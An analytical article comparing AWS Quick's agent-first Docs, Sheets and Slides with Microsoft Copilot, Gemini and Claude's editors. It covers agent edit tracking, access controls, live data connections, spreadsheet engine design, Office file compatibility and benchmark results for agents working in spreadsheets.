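Anthropic now competes with companies that own part of it. Amazon is one of its largest investors, and Microsoft has a stake on which it recorded a $3.2 billion gain in the quarter that ended in June 2026. Anthropic's models reportedly power parts of Copilot and Quick, but Anthropic also sells its own add-ins for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, which do some of the same work as Copilot, Gemini and Quick's extensions.

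Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it some protection if customers choose Claude over Quick. Suppose a company uses Quick to update a spreadsheet, and a Claude model does the work. Amazon gets the subscription, and Anthropic presumably gets paid for the model. If the company moves that spreadsheet to Claude Sheets, Amazon loses a user of its office software, but its stake may become more valuable.

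The arrangement is risky for Amazon and Microsoft because a supplier with its own apps could keep its best features for itself. Microsoft has prepared for this. Nadella told investors in July that every model in Microsoft's system is "substitutable", and that one of the company's own models matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. By October, 90% of Copilot requests used an automatic mode that picks a model for each task.

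### Three ways to combine an editor with an agent

Microsoft and Google added AI to established editors, Amazon built new editors around agents, and Anthropic added its own editor to its assistant. The table shows each product's status on 30 November 2026.

| Product | Design | Release status | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | AI added to an established editor | Generally available | $30 per user per month at its 2023 launch, plus Microsoft 365; also part of E7 at $99; some agent work costs extra |
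| Gemini in Docs, Sheets and Slides | AI added to an established editor | Generally available | Included in Business and Enterprise plans since January 2025 |
| Quick Docs, Sheets and Slides | New editor built around agents | Previews due in December 2026 and January 2027 | No extra charge with a Quick subscription |
| Claude Sheets and Whiteboards | Assistant with its own editor | Beta | Included in paid Claude plans |
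| Claude Data | Assistant with its own data tools | Generally available, with some features in beta | Included in paid Claude plans |

Microsoft argues that Copilot was passive in 2023 because the models were weak, not because of its apps. It says that once the models improved, Copilot could use the pivot tables, animations and citations that Microsoft had spent decades building. Employees can keep their files and habits, and Copilot can draw on the record of a company's people, documents, emails and meetings that Microsoft 365 already holds, which Nadella calls one of the most important databases in any company.

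By contrast, AWS's case for agent-first software implies that better models will not be enough, because Word's designers had only human users in mind. In a new editor, agents can answer comments, propose edits and detect when a figure changes in another system. For instance, when a salesperson records a deal in the customer database, it can appear in a finance spreadsheet as a suggestion with a link to its source.

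So far, the evidence on this dispute favors Microsoft. Copilot became more popular when Microsoft gave it better models and more control over Word and Excel, and users did not have to switch editors. AWS's own extensions also work inside Word and Excel, which would be difficult if those programs were a poor fit for agents. AWS could still be right about teams in which several people and agents work on one file all day, but outsiders have not yet been able to compare Quick Docs with Word on such work.

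Anthropic argues that people were already planning projects and drafting budgets with Claude, then moving the results to another program, where Claude couldn't follow later changes. Customers had the same complaint about Quick. Anthropic's solution is to keep the work in Claude for as long as that is convenient, then pass it to a partner's software. This aim is more modest than Amazon's, and because Claude Sheets doesn't have to replace Excel to be useful, Anthropic could release it while it was still simple.

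The three products would handle a hiring budget differently. A manager with Copilot would probably open last year's Excel workbook and ask for an updated version, keeping the finance department's formulas. With Claude, the manager could describe the team's plans and get a new sheet within minutes, which is quicker if there is no old workbook but less helpful if finance insists on its own workbook. Quick Sheets is the most ambitious and least proven of the three designs. It is supposed to handle both situations, since it is a full spreadsheet program that can also import Excel files.

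In other respects the designs are becoming more alike. Amazon, like Anthropic, started with an assistant, and Quick was available for a year before it gained an editor. Microsoft started with the editor and has now put Word inside Copilot. All three companies want employees to begin the day in an assistant and open their files from there.

An employee may end up with several such assistants. Russell Jukes, the chief digital information officer of the IT services company DXC Technology, told Millward that people there use whichever AI belongs to the program they are in, such as Copilot for an email and Quick's tools for work in Quick. "No one has quite nailed the AI interface situation," he said. He thought Amazon had an advantage because it also owns the layers of technology beneath the assistant. DXC is an AWS partner and uses Quick, so he isn't a neutral source. Amazon does have this advantage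 over Anthropic, which doesn't run a cloud service where companies keep their databases. The advantage is smaller over Microsoft and Google, which have large clouds as well as the office files.

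## How people and agents edit the same file

In Quick Docs, a person can assign work to an agent by writing a comment, just as they would with a colleague. The agent looks up the information it needs, edits the file and leaves its change for someone to accept or reject.

### One edit from start to finish

Suppose a marketing manager reviewing a launch plan notices that the budget paragraph was written before last week's meeting with the finance team. The manager mentions Quick in a comment on the paragraph and asks for the new budget. According to an AWS notice in Releasebot's *Amazon Release Notes* (2026), Quick then makes the change and replies in the comment thread. The manager could also ask a specialist agent, such as a legal reviewer, to check the whole plan.

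Quick first searches email, chat and other systems through its connectors to find the budget. Once it starts editing, colleagues who have the plan open can see its cursor in the budget paragraph and briefly avoid editing it. But the agent is more likely to make a mistake before it edits, when it has to choose between the figure in the meeting notes and a revised figure in a later email, and the cursor doesn't show that choice.

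The new budget appears as a tracked edit. According to AWS's notice, each change shows who made it and where the information came from. Faisal reports that the file records whether a person or an agent made each edit. The manager can open the meeting notes, compare the figures and accept the change. Someone who reads the plan a month later should be able to tell that an agent wrote the new figure.

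Thakkar writes that agents "can" make tracked edits, which is weaker than a promise that every change by an agent will wait for approval. AWS hasn't said whether the record names both the person who asked for an edit and the person who accepted it. A company that later finds a wrong budget in the plan will want to ask both people about the decision. It is also unclear what happens if a colleague rewrites the paragraph while the agent is still searching.

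### The knowledge graph and the changelog

Quick's knowledge graph is a stored map of the people, projects, files and decisions in a user's work and how they relate. AWS's user guide *Your knowledge graph and My context* calls the items entities and the links between them edges. The launch would be an entity, with edges to the finance director, the budget meeting and the team's chat channel. When the manager asks about the launch, Quick can follow those edges to a few likely sources instead of treating every message in the mailbox alike.

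If the auto-ingest setting is on, Quick builds a separate graph for each user from the apps that person has connected. Users can open the graph, select an entity and see which files and messages it came from. They can also rename an entity, move it to another category or delete it.

The guide gives no instructions for correcting a single connection in the graph, so a user whose graph ties a meeting to the wrong project may have to delete the meeting. Resetting the graph permanently removes everything in it, but if auto-ingest stays on, Quick can rebuild it from the same sources and might repeat the mistake.

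Quick keeps a graph for each user and a changelog for each file. Thakkar says Quick uses both to track a document's progress and decisions, so it can offer new recommendations when someone asks. For example, Quick might suggest dropping a trade show from the launch plan, and the manager might reject the edit because the company has already paid for its stand. If a colleague asks how to save money the next day, Quick is supposed to suggest something else.

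For this to work across a team, the changelog would need to include the rejected suggestion, and preferably the reason for rejecting it, because the colleague has a different graph that may contain nothing about the trade show. AWS hasn't said whether the changelog keeps rejections or who can read it.

Repeating a rejected suggestion would sometimes be useful. If the manager rejects a correct figure by mistake, an agent that avoids repeating itself could leave the wrong one in the plan. Quick could suggest the correct figure again when new evidence arrives, but AWS hasn't said whether it will.

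AWS is also developing a shared graph called AWS Context. According to Enterprise AI World's *AWS Context Streamlines Intelligence for AI Agents*, it extends Quick's technology from one person's work to a whole organization, and data specialists review the relationships the software infers before putting them to use. Hundreds of thousands of people already use the graph technology in Quick every day. A shared graph could give two colleagues' agents the same definition of a launch budget, but AWS hasn't said whether Quick Docs will use it.

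### What each person's agent can read

Thakkar writes that employees bring their own "personalized intelligence" to a file, and gives examples of a sales lead and a finance partner each turning to "their agent". So two people working in the same document seem to have separate agents with different information, and could get different answers to the same question. AWS tells users that their knowledge graph is private to them.

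The systems where a company keeps its files set most of the limits on what an agent can read. For SharePoint, Microsoft's file storage and sharing service, Quick copies each document's access list and uses it to narrow its search. It then checks the user's current rights with SharePoint before it answers, according to *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for SharePoint knowledge bases* (2026). If an employee has just left the acquisitions team, Quick's copied list may be out of date, but the second check should still block that team's files.

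A company can specify who may read each document in S3, AWS's storage service. New permissions probably take some time to apply, because AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for ACL support for S3* (2026) indicates that Quick has to index the affected documents again. The company must turn on these controls when it creates a knowledge base, which is a collection of sources that Quick can search, and can't change that choice later. With the controls on, Quick leaves out any document that has no permission entry. This is the safer default, although an agent may then miss a relevant file without the user knowing.

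Faisal reports that documents in Quick Docs stay private until their owner shares them. Users have a library of the documents they created and those that others shared with them. AWS hasn't published which levels of access an owner can grant. Elsewhere in Quick, people can be owners or viewers of a knowledge base. AWS's *Sharing flows* describes viewers and co-owners of automated routines, which some organizations review before an employee can share them.

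Quick Docs will probably need at least one more role, for people who can comment or suggest changes but not accept them. Without it, anyone who can edit a contract could ask an agent for a change and then approve it alone.

The hardest case is when two people with different access rights edit the same file. Suppose a personnel manager and a department head are writing a hiring plan, and only the personnel manager may open the salary records. If the personnel manager asks Quick for the average salary in a team of three, Quick checks that manager's access rights, finds the records and adds the average to the plan, where the department head can read it.

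Quick would have followed the salary file's rules, but those rules don't apply once the number is in another document. A person could disclose the same number by copying it, but they would have opened the salary file and had a chance to notice that it was confidential. The approval step may not prevent the disclosure, because if everyone in the file can see pending edits, as people usually can in Word, the department head could read the average before the personnel manager decides whether to accept it.

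The department head would also be a poor reviewer of that edit, because they couldn't open the file cited in the source note to check the figure.

AWS hasn't said whether Quick warns users in such cases or hides the text from some readers. It also hasn't explained whose access rights apply when one person starts a comment thread and another continues it. It is similarly unclear how Quick handles data connections, since one employee may link a file to a database that others using the file aren't allowed to open.

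### Live data and suggestions

A live data connection links figures in a document, spreadsheet or presentation to a database or app, so the figures change when the source does. Thakkar says the sources can include S3, Amazon Aurora (an AWS database service) and the systems that Quick already connects to. Quick can also suggest an edit after an email, a meeting, a colleague's comment or a news story.

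A suggestion takes more judgment than copying a number. A program can copy the price of a deal from a database field, but an agent that reads "we could probably do 12% if they sign by March" in an email has to recognize that the discount is not yet approved.

Accounts of the announcement differ on which updates a person must approve. CNBC reported that files in Quick Sheets stay up to date with new records in AWS databases "without manual work", according to an excerpt on Slashdot. But *AWS Expands Amazon Quick With AI-Native Apps* (Millward, 2026) describes a new deal in a customer database reaching the finance spreadsheet as a suggestion linked to its source. GeekRadar describes such a change as flowing into the projection and treats suggestions as a separate process.

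| What happens | What Quick does | Does a person have to approve it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new record enters an AWS database | Updates the connected spreadsheet | Apparently not, according to CNBC |
| A salesperson records a deal in the customer database | Updates the finance forecast | Yes, according to Millward; GeekRadar mentions no approval |
| An email, meeting or comment affects a draft | Proposes an edit | Yes |
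| Someone needs a follow-up message | Prepares the message | Yes, before Quick sends it |

CNBC and Millward could both be right, because they describe different data sources. "Without manual work" could also mean that nobody has to retype the number, even though someone still clicks to accept it. Millward's version seems more reliable for customer databases because it is more specific and comes from AWS. Thakkar says the agent keeps data "up to date as the numbers change", which fits either reading.

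Both arrangements have drawbacks. If every update needs approval, a forecast connected to 500 deals could produce so many suggestions that the finance team accepts them without checking. Without approval, a salesperson who types an extra zero changes the forecast, and finance may not notice. Using both arrangements in one file can also make it temporarily inconsistent. A table might already show that sales fell while the sentence below it still says they rose, because its author hasn't reviewed the suggested correction.

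In the notice on Releasebot, AWS says the new alerts show their sources and that Quick sends nothing without the user's approval. That promise covers sending messages and may not cover editing files. AWS also says Quick can revise a proposal the user has promised to colleagues, then alert the user by phone if the matter is urgent. It is unclear whether Quick revises the shared proposal itself or a separate copy.

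In *AWS Quick's agent waits for someone to remember the email*, Reynar (2026) fairly objects that the agent in AWS's example of the sales lead can update the slide from the customer's email only after a person remembers that the email exists. Reynar was writing for this+that, whose competing product turns requests in messages into tasks.

The alerts are meant to solve this problem, but they work only if one person's agent has access to both the new information and the file it affects. In Thakkar's example of the new discount rates, a finance employee's agent can suggest the change to the forecast spreadsheet only if that employee is allowed to read a record of the leaders' meeting. A leader's agent can read the record but may have no information about the spreadsheet.

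### A renewal in three files

AWS's demonstration images, published by GeekWire and described by GeekRadar, show one customer's renewal in a presentation, a sales forecast and a document. In the presentation, a specific heading replaces a generic one and announces that the customer will renew for three years, at $384,000 annually. In the forecast, a person or an agent edits a cell. The document still gives the term as one year, so Quick leaves a comment citing call notes and lets the author decide whether to accept the change.

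The annual price is $384,000 for both a one-year and a three-year renewal. If that price stays flat, the total commitment rises from $384,000 to $1,152,000. The correct edit therefore depends on whether a file contains the annual price or the total commitment.

| Place | Correct result | A mistake that looks plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Slide headline | Three-year renewal at $384,000 a year | $1,152,000 a year |
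| Forecast cell for first-year revenue | Stays at $384,000 | $1,152,000 |
| Forecast cells for the second and third years | $384,000 in each, now under contract | No change |
| Forecast cell for total commitment | Rises from $384,000 to $1,152,000 | Stays at $384,000 |
| Sentence in the document | "One year" becomes "three years" | A later sentence keeps the old end date |

GeekRadar doesn't specify which kind of forecast cell the agent changes in the demonstration. Suppose the agent enters $1,152,000 as first-year revenue. A reviewer who follows the link to the call notes will find a three-year renewal at $384,000 a year, which comes to $1,152,000. The source is real and the arithmetic is correct, but the forecast for that year is $768,000 too high. To catch the error, the reviewer has to check the column heading as well as the source.

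A missed edit would be harder to catch, because the reviewer would have nothing to accept or reject. Many sales forecasts multiply the value of a possible deal by its chance of closing. If this one gave renewals in the second and third years a 70% chance, it would show $268,800 for each year. Quick could update the slide and the document correctly but leave those two cells unchanged, and the reviewer would see no tracked edit there.

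The same renewal could also enter the forecast twice, once by each route. A salesperson might record it in the customer database, which adds $384,000 to the forecast through a live connection. Quick might then read the call notes and suggest adding it again, which would bring the first year to $768,000. Both entries would have a genuine source. Whether this can happen depends on how Quick matches a conversation to a database record, which AWS hasn't explained.

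The call notes may be the wrong source, because a customer who agrees to three years on the phone hasn't necessarily signed for three years. The sales team may put the longer term on a slide while finance waits for the contract before changing the forecast. The files would then disagree for a good reason, but a colleague who saw only one of them could easily be misled. AWS hasn't described a way to review all three edits together.

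Tracked edits also get harder to read as their number grows. Ink & Switch, a research lab that has experimented with ways to display changes in text, found existing displays "often very noisy", including suggested edits in Google Docs. It also said that getting an overview of what has changed can be hard. If an agent rewords 20 sentences and changes one contract term, the important edit may look much like the others.

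For a January trial, GeekRadar sensibly suggests changing one assumption in the renewal forecast, seeing which cells recalculate, and checking that the slide still labels its figure as annual. The trial should also include a file that Quick ought to change but hasn't been told about.

### Whether older apps can do the same

AWS's own Word extension is evidence against Thakkar's case for new apps, which rests on the claim that "bolted-on" AI in older tools is "never used to its full potential". AWS says the extension's suggestions appear in Word's built-in track changes and comments. The extension can also add information from the company's knowledge sources in Quick and act in other connected programs. A lawyer could therefore open the renewal document in Word, ask Quick to compare its term with the call notes, and accept the correction there. Colleagues could do much the same with the forecast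 in Excel and the slide in PowerPoint. This would take three programs and three requests, but it could produce the same edits.

Word and Google Docs already have much of what AWS demonstrated. Google's *Get on the same page*, an older post about Docs, explains how to preview a document with every suggestion accepted or rejected, apply all of them at once, and name versions of a file.

| Feature | In Word or Google Docs already | What Quick Docs is meant to add |
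|---|---|---|
| Tracked edits | Yes, in both | Agents' edits show their source |
| Comments assigned to a colleague | Yes, in both | A person can assign them to Quick |
| Cursors | Yes, for people | Quick has its own |
| History of changes | Yes, in both | Quick uses it to avoid repeating suggestions |
| Live data | Mainly in the companion spreadsheet programs | Connections in documents and slides too |

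AWS has published little about the architecture behind the phrase "agent-first". Judging by the features, the main technical change is that the editor treats an agent as a separate participant in the file, with its own cursor and entries in the record of edits. The agent can also use the file's history and data connections. An extension usually works through the account of the person who opened it, so the document may show its edits under that person's name. Separate attribution matters little to someone working alone, but it could save a lot of time when something goes wrong in a contract with five human editors and two agents.

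An agent in Quick Docs may also be able to respond to news while nobody is using the file. Quick's Word extension can't, because it doesn't read a document while its panel is closed. But AWS says it chose that limit to put privacy ahead of "features and convenience", so the limit is weak evidence that Word itself prevents such work. Companies that value the limit may be uneasy about an editor whose agent can read a file while nobody is using it.

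AWS's strong claim, that an agent can't do this work well in an older app, is therefore hard to defend. It is more plausible that a new editor makes agents' work easier to follow when several people share a file, and customers can test this in the preview. Microsoft and Google could copy much of the editor's design, for example by giving their assistants a cursor or attaching a source to each edit.

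Dotson (2026), in *AWS introduces AI-native office suite and Kiro integration for Quick*, thinks competition will increasingly depend in part on which product holds the context of employees' work. In the renewal example, changing "one year" to "three years" is easier than finding the call notes and working out which files mention the old term. Quick's connectors and knowledge graph could help an agent with those harder tasks in Word as well as in Quick Docs.

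## The spreadsheet engine and Microsoft file formats

Quick Sheets has its own calculation engine. When an agent enters a new price in a forecast, the engine recalculates every figure that depends on it. According to Faisal, Sivasubramanian described Quick Sheets as the hardest of the three apps to build.

Quick could already produce spreadsheets without such an engine. GeekRadar points out that AWS's user guide describes a workbook, made in Quick's chat, with several scenarios and Excel formulas that recalculate when the inputs change. But Excel does the calculating when someone opens the downloaded workbook there, while Amazon is responsible for the answers in Quick Sheets.

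### How a spreadsheet recalculates

A spreadsheet engine first parses each formula, breaking it into operations and the cells they refer to. It then records which cells depend on which. When a value changes, the engine uses that record to find the affected cells and recalculates each one only after the cells it depends on are up to date.

An example with three cells shows why the order matters. Suppose A1 holds the annual price of a three-year renewal, A2 holds the total commitment, and A3 holds the amount left after the first year. The annual price then rises from $384,000 to $400,000.

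| Cell | Contents | Before the change | After, in the right order | After, if A3 goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The annual price | $384,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| A2 | =A1*3 | $1,152,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| A3 | =A2-A1 | $768,000 | $800,000 | $752,000 |

A3 depends on both other cells. If the engine calculates A3 before A2, it subtracts the new price from the old total and gets $752,000, which is $48,000 too low. The engine therefore has to calculate A2 first, even if someone typed the formula in A3 earlier or put it higher up the sheet.

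In a workbook with a million formulas, this record also saves a lot of work, because the engine can skip any cell that doesn't depend on the change. That is harder with formulas that use functions like Excel's INDIRECT, which builds a cell address from text, because the engine can't determine which cell it needs until it runs the formula. Excel therefore recalculates such formulas after every change.

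Other workbooks contain a loop. For example, a company's interest cost may depend on its debt, while its debt depends on how much cash is left after paying interest, so neither can be calculated first. Excel normally warns the user about a loop, but if the user turns on a setting, it repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. Some financial models rely on this.

All of this is conventional software, which gives the same result each time for the same formulas and inputs. An agent can still write the wrong formula, but it doesn't have to do the arithmetic.

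### Storing a table by column

Thakkar writes that Quick Sheets uses an "in-memory columnar engine". AWS has published little else about the design, but columnar systems have long been common in databases and generally work in similar ways.

"In-memory" means that the data sits in the computer's working memory, which is much faster to read than a disk. Excel also keeps an open workbook in memory, so this part of the description is less distinctive. "Columnar" refers to the order in which the engine stores the values. Take a small table of deals:

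| Customer | Region | Annual price |
|---|---|---|
| Adler | West | 384,000 |
| Birch | East | 120,000 |
| Cole | West | 96,000 |

A system that stores data by row keeps each deal together: Adler, West, 384,000, then Birch, East, 120,000, and so on. A columnar system stores the three customers, then the three regions, then the three prices, so it can add up the prices by reading only the last group.

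The difference isn't noticeable with three deals, but suppose the table has a million rows and ten columns, and each value takes up eight bytes. The table is then 80 megabytes, and the price column is only 8. Processors typically fetch memory in blocks of 64 bytes. Each block holds eight prices if the table is stored by column, but at most one if it is stored by row, because the prices are then 80 bytes apart. Reading prices from a table stored by row therefore leaves most of the fetched data unused.

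Filters benefit too. To total the deals in the West, the engine scans the region column, records the matching positions, and reads only those prices. Because the region column repeats a few values many times, the engine can also replace each name with a short code, which saves memory and speeds up the comparison. Pivot tables group and total columns similarly, so they should also run quickly.

This is helpful for a sheet with a live data connection to a large database table. It does much less for other kinds of spreadsheet work:

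- In a ten-year loan schedule, each month's balance depends on the month before. The engine has to calculate 120 balances one after another, however it stores them.
- Inserting a row in the middle of a table can affect every column. Columnar systems often keep recent changes in a separate area and merge them later, which makes the software more complicated.
- People often put a title, a blank cell and a note in the same column as their numbers. The engine then has to check what each cell contains, and loses some of its speed.

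Faisal reports that AWS designed the engine for the huge financial models built by its own finance team. Columnar storage probably helps more with the data that feeds such models than with the models themselves. Financial models often have a column for each month and a row for each item, such as rent or salaries. Adding up a year's rent then means reading one value from each of 12 columns, which is the kind of read that columnar storage handles worst. For such calculations, a fast programming language and a good record of dependencies should matter more.

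The idea isn't new to office software either. Excel has for years had an in-memory columnar engine in a feature called the Data Model, which stores large tables separately from the ordinary grid and lets users analyze them with pivot tables. AWS also has one, called SPICE, in Quick Sight, Quick's data analysis tool. It is unclear whether Quick Sheets shares any code with SPICE. The new part may be that Amazon runs the ordinary grid on a columnar engine, so users get the speed without learning a separate feature.

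AWS hasn't published speed measurements or a maximum sheet size. An Excel worksheet can hold 1,048,576 rows, so a company that regularly reaches this limit has good reason to ask AWS about both. The storage method hardly matters for something like a department's travel budget.

### Rust and AI coding assistants

Amazon wrote the calculation engine in Rust, a language that produces fast programs. Rust's compiler also catches many mistakes in how a program uses memory before the program runs. In some other languages, such mistakes can crash a program or let an attacker in.

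A handful of Amazon engineers built Quick Sheets with AI coding assistants, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is taking on Microsoft Office* (2026). Rust suits AI-assisted coding because its compiler catches some of the assistants' mistakes before anyone runs the code. But it doesn't check whether a formula gives the answer an accountant expects. For example, a Rust program that calculates A3 before A2 would still compile, and would wrongly show $752,000.

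Experiments at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, give some idea of how far agents can get with such a project. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes a large group of agents that built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of polished software. Cursor later returned to rebuilding the database program SQLite in Rust from its documentation alone, a task its earlier agents had struggled with.

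A new spreadsheet engine is a similar project, since the agents have to reproduce the behavior of an existing program. Excel's documentation explains what each function is for, but it doesn't cover every odd case that people's workbooks depend on. Amazon's engineers could run a formula in Excel and compare the results, which gave them a big advantage over a team working only from documentation.

They could do this in bulk, because an Excel file stores each formula together with its most recent result. A test program could open thousands of old workbooks, recalculate every formula in the new engine, and list the cells where the result differs from the stored one. It would need to skip functions such as TODAY, whose results are supposed to change. The test would be demanding, and agents could fix many of the differences it found without much help.

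AWS hasn't published how it tested the engine, so it isn't known whether Amazon did anything like this. The finance team's models would be an obvious place to start testing, but AWS hasn't said that the team now uses Quick Sheets for real work. Quick Sheets has no record of internal use like that of Quick Docs. Its faults would also be the hardest to see, because a total that is 2% too low doesn't stand out the way a misplaced heading does in a document.

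The use of AI assistants isn't a strong reason to distrust the engine, because people also make mistakes when they copy a complicated program's behavior. The size of the team may matter more, because a small team can write a lot of code with AI but still has to decide the correct answer in thousands of unusual cases.

### What "more than 500 functions" means

A function is a ready-made calculation, such as SUM or AVERAGE. Thakkar says Quick Sheets supports more than 500 "popular" functions, so that teams can keep using the formulas they know. That is about as many as Microsoft lists for Excel and Google lists for Sheets, roughly 500 each.

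Quick Sheets, Excel and Google Sheets can't all have the same functions, because Excel's and Google's differ. Google Sheets has IMPORTRANGE, which fetches cells from another Google spreadsheet, and GOOGLEFINANCE, which looks up share prices. It lacks Excel's group of functions for reading business databases. AWS's announcement doesn't list the functions in Quick Sheets. Frontier's *AWS Quick Adds AI-Native Docs, Sheets and Slides* (2026) treats the total number of functions as a vendor's claim, not an independent measure of how complete the app is.

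Most workbooks use only a few common functions, so the average user may never come across a missing one. But if a forecast converts currencies in a single cell using a function Quick Sheets lacks, every total that depends on that cell will show an error.

Different answers from a function that both programs have are worse than an error message, which at least alerts the user to a problem. GeekRadar makes the general point that a function count can't establish how a particular team's workbook will behave. The answers can differ for several well-known reasons.

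Lookups are a common source of differences between spreadsheet engines. VLOOKUP finds a value in a table, which should be in ascending order unless the user asks for an exact match. Suppose a discount table lists order sizes of 100, 500 and 250, in that order, with discounts of 5%, 12% and 8%, and a salesperson looks up an order of 300. An engine that checks every row for the largest size not above 300 will find 250 and return 8%. A faster engine starts in the middle and, because 500 is too big, checks only the rows above it, where it finds 100 and returns 5%. The mistake is in the table, but a company that has quoted 5% for years would find the discount changed to 8% after moving the file to an engine that checks every row.

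Dates can also shift. Excel stores a date as a number of days, usually counted from the start of 1900, but some workbooks, particularly older ones made on Macs, count from 1904. If the new program doesn't apply that setting, every date in the workbook moves by 1,462 days, or about four years. The error would be easy to spot in a column of recent invoices, but harder to spot in a hidden sheet that calculates when contracts expire.

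Other differences are tiny. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so the result of a long sum can depend slightly on the order of the additions. In Excel, =.5-.4-.1 gives exactly 0 because the program rounds the tiny remainder to zero, but =1*(.5-.4-.1) gives a number just below zero. A columnar engine may split a long column into parts, add up the parts at the same time and combine the results, which changes the order of the additions and usually alters the total by far less than a cent. But accountants often add a cell that checks whether two totals are exactly equal, and that cell could switch from "OK" to "Error" even though nothing important has changed.

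A new engine also has to follow Excel's own conventions. Excel evaluates =-2^2 as 4, whereas the usual rule in mathematics gives −4. An engine that returned −4 would be wrong for its purpose, because the people who wrote the old workbooks checked them against Excel.

### What is inside a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file

The modern Office files that Quick's apps will import and export are compressed folders of smaller files. Anyone can see what is inside an Excel workbook by changing its extension from .xlsx to .zip and opening it. The workbook contains a file for each sheet, with the formulas and their last results, and others for the formatting, charts and links. A Word document contains the text, styles, comments and tracked changes, including who made each change and when. A PowerPoint file contains a file for each slide, the templates that set the fonts and colors, and often a small Excel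 workbook for each chart.

Microsoft's formats are the basis of a published international standard, so Amazon can find out how to read them, though the standard runs to thousands of pages. Amazon's app also needs an equivalent for each feature it reads. If there isn't one, the app can drop the feature, replace it with something similar, or turn it into a fixed picture or number.

These parts commonly cause trouble when people move files from Office to another program:

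| Part of the file | Why it is hard to convert | What the user may notice |
|---|---|---|
| Macros | They are small programs that give instructions to Excel or Word itself | A button that used to prepare the monthly report does nothing |
| Links to other workbooks | They often point to a folder on the company's own network | Figures look right but stop updating |
| Imported data and large pivot tables | They may depend on Excel's own data tools | The table appears but can't be refreshed |
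| Page layout in Word | Small differences in fonts and spacing move every line after them | A signature block slips onto a new page |
| Animations and diagrams in PowerPoint | The new app may have no matching effect or shape | Objects appear all at once or can't be edited |

Macros are the clearest obstacle. Google Sheets can't run Excel's macros either, so companies that move to it have to rewrite them. An AI agent might be quite good at rewriting them, or might do a macro's job directly when someone asks. But a finance team would probably prefer a rewritten program, because it would perform the same steps every month, while an agent might do them slightly differently.

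Broken links are easier to miss. For example, a forecast might take its exchange rate from the treasury department's workbook. Excel saves the last known rate in the forecast file, so the file can look correct after import. If the new app can't reach the treasury workbook, the forecast will keep using November's rate in March. A live data connection could replace the link, but only if someone notices the link.

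AWS has said very little about this. The notice for the Quick Docs preview, reproduced in Releasebot's *Amazon Quicksight Updates & Release Notes* (2026), doesn't discuss file conversion. Frontier concludes that the announcement alone doesn't establish broad compatibility, and advises companies to use a trial to check that they keep the formatting and review controls they need.

Quick already creates Office files, which is encouraging, but importing them is harder. *Transforming professional work* (2026), a summary of an AWS blog post, says the files Quick creates in chat are fully editable native Office files with working formulas. Quick can also copy a company's templates. When it creates a workbook, it can stick to the features it handles well, but when it imports one, it has to handle whatever other people put there, which may include old macros that nobody in the company understands.

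### Exporting and importing again

Exporting also causes problems, because Quick's apps have features that Microsoft's formats weren't designed for. A draft exported from Quick Docs could lose its context, as drafts exported from Quick's chat can.

A company might write a contract in Quick Docs and send it to a customer's lawyers, who use Word. Word's format stores the text, date and author of a tracked change, so Amazon could record an agent's edit under the name "AWS Quick" and put the source in a comment. But if the source were call notes in Quick, the lawyers couldn't open the link, and the company might not want to reveal that the notes exist. When the lawyers return the contract, Quick Docs would have to match their changes to its own history of the file. Otherwise, it would treat the contract as a new document, and Quick might repeat suggestions that the company had already rejected.

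A forecast with a live connection is likely to lose more when exported to Excel. Excel can connect to databases, but it needs separate settings and passwords to do so. The exported workbook would probably contain the figures from the time of export. That is fine for a board meeting, where everyone needs to see the same numbers, but a nuisance for a colleague who has to keep working on the forecast in Excel.

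The Microsoft 365 extensions avoid most of these problems because the file stays in Microsoft's format and Excel still runs its macros and follows its links. Companies with complicated workbooks therefore have a strong reason to use the extensions first and keep Quick Sheets for new work.

Companies that want to try Quick Sheets in January can take a copy of a workbook they know well, change an important input, such as the exchange rate, in both Quick Sheets and Excel, and compare every total. Without that change, Quick Sheets might only be displaying the results that Excel stored in the file. The companies can then export the copy, open it in Excel and change the input again to check that the formulas haven't turned into plain numbers.

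## How reliable and secure AI agents are with office files

No independent test of Quick Docs, Quick Sheets or Quick Slides seems to have appeared by 5 December 2026, when only invited customers could open Docs and the other two previews hadn't begun. The closest evidence comes from tests of other agents on similar work. In most of these tests, agents deliver a file that opens and get many of the requested changes right, but they often make at least one mistake, which can be hard to spot.

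Researchers usually test agents with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. The scores depend on both the model and its harness, the software that lets it open files, run code and check its work. Quick has its own harness, so a model's score in another company's product is only a rough guide to how it would do in Quick.

### Building and repairing spreadsheets

The original SpreadsheetBench, from 2024, drew its tasks from questions on Excel forums. Most of the tasks involve a small change to a workbook with one or two sheets, and the best agents now solve nearly all of them. *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* (Sigurðarson, 2026) reports that an agent from the company GRID, using a Claude Sonnet model, scored 91.25% on 400 checked tasks.

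The tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) are closer to office work. The average workbook has about 12 sheets, and the agent has to change almost 600 cells. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35% of the 321 tasks, and only 12% of those where it had to find and fix errors without being told where they were. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times, so the scores are out of date, but they still show that getting most cells right can leave most workbooks with errors. In the financial modeling tasks, Opus 4.6 got about 90% of the cells it was supposed to change right, but only 34% of its workbooks were right in every cell.

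*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on a harder job. More than 20 agents, each a model paired with a harness, had to build 101 financial workbooks from scratch. The hardest would take an experienced person an estimated 33 hours. To pass, a workbook had to answer every question correctly and break very few of 128 other rules, such as keeping numbers out of formulas so that a colleague can change an assumption in one place. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks.

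Some of those failures were about presentation. On the numbers alone, the best agent got every answer right in 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and in 45% of the hardest. Poeltl and colleagues went through all the workbooks with wrong answers and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share of workbooks with wrong answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
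| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget figure that excludes it |
| Technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Faulty construction | 11% | Modeling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

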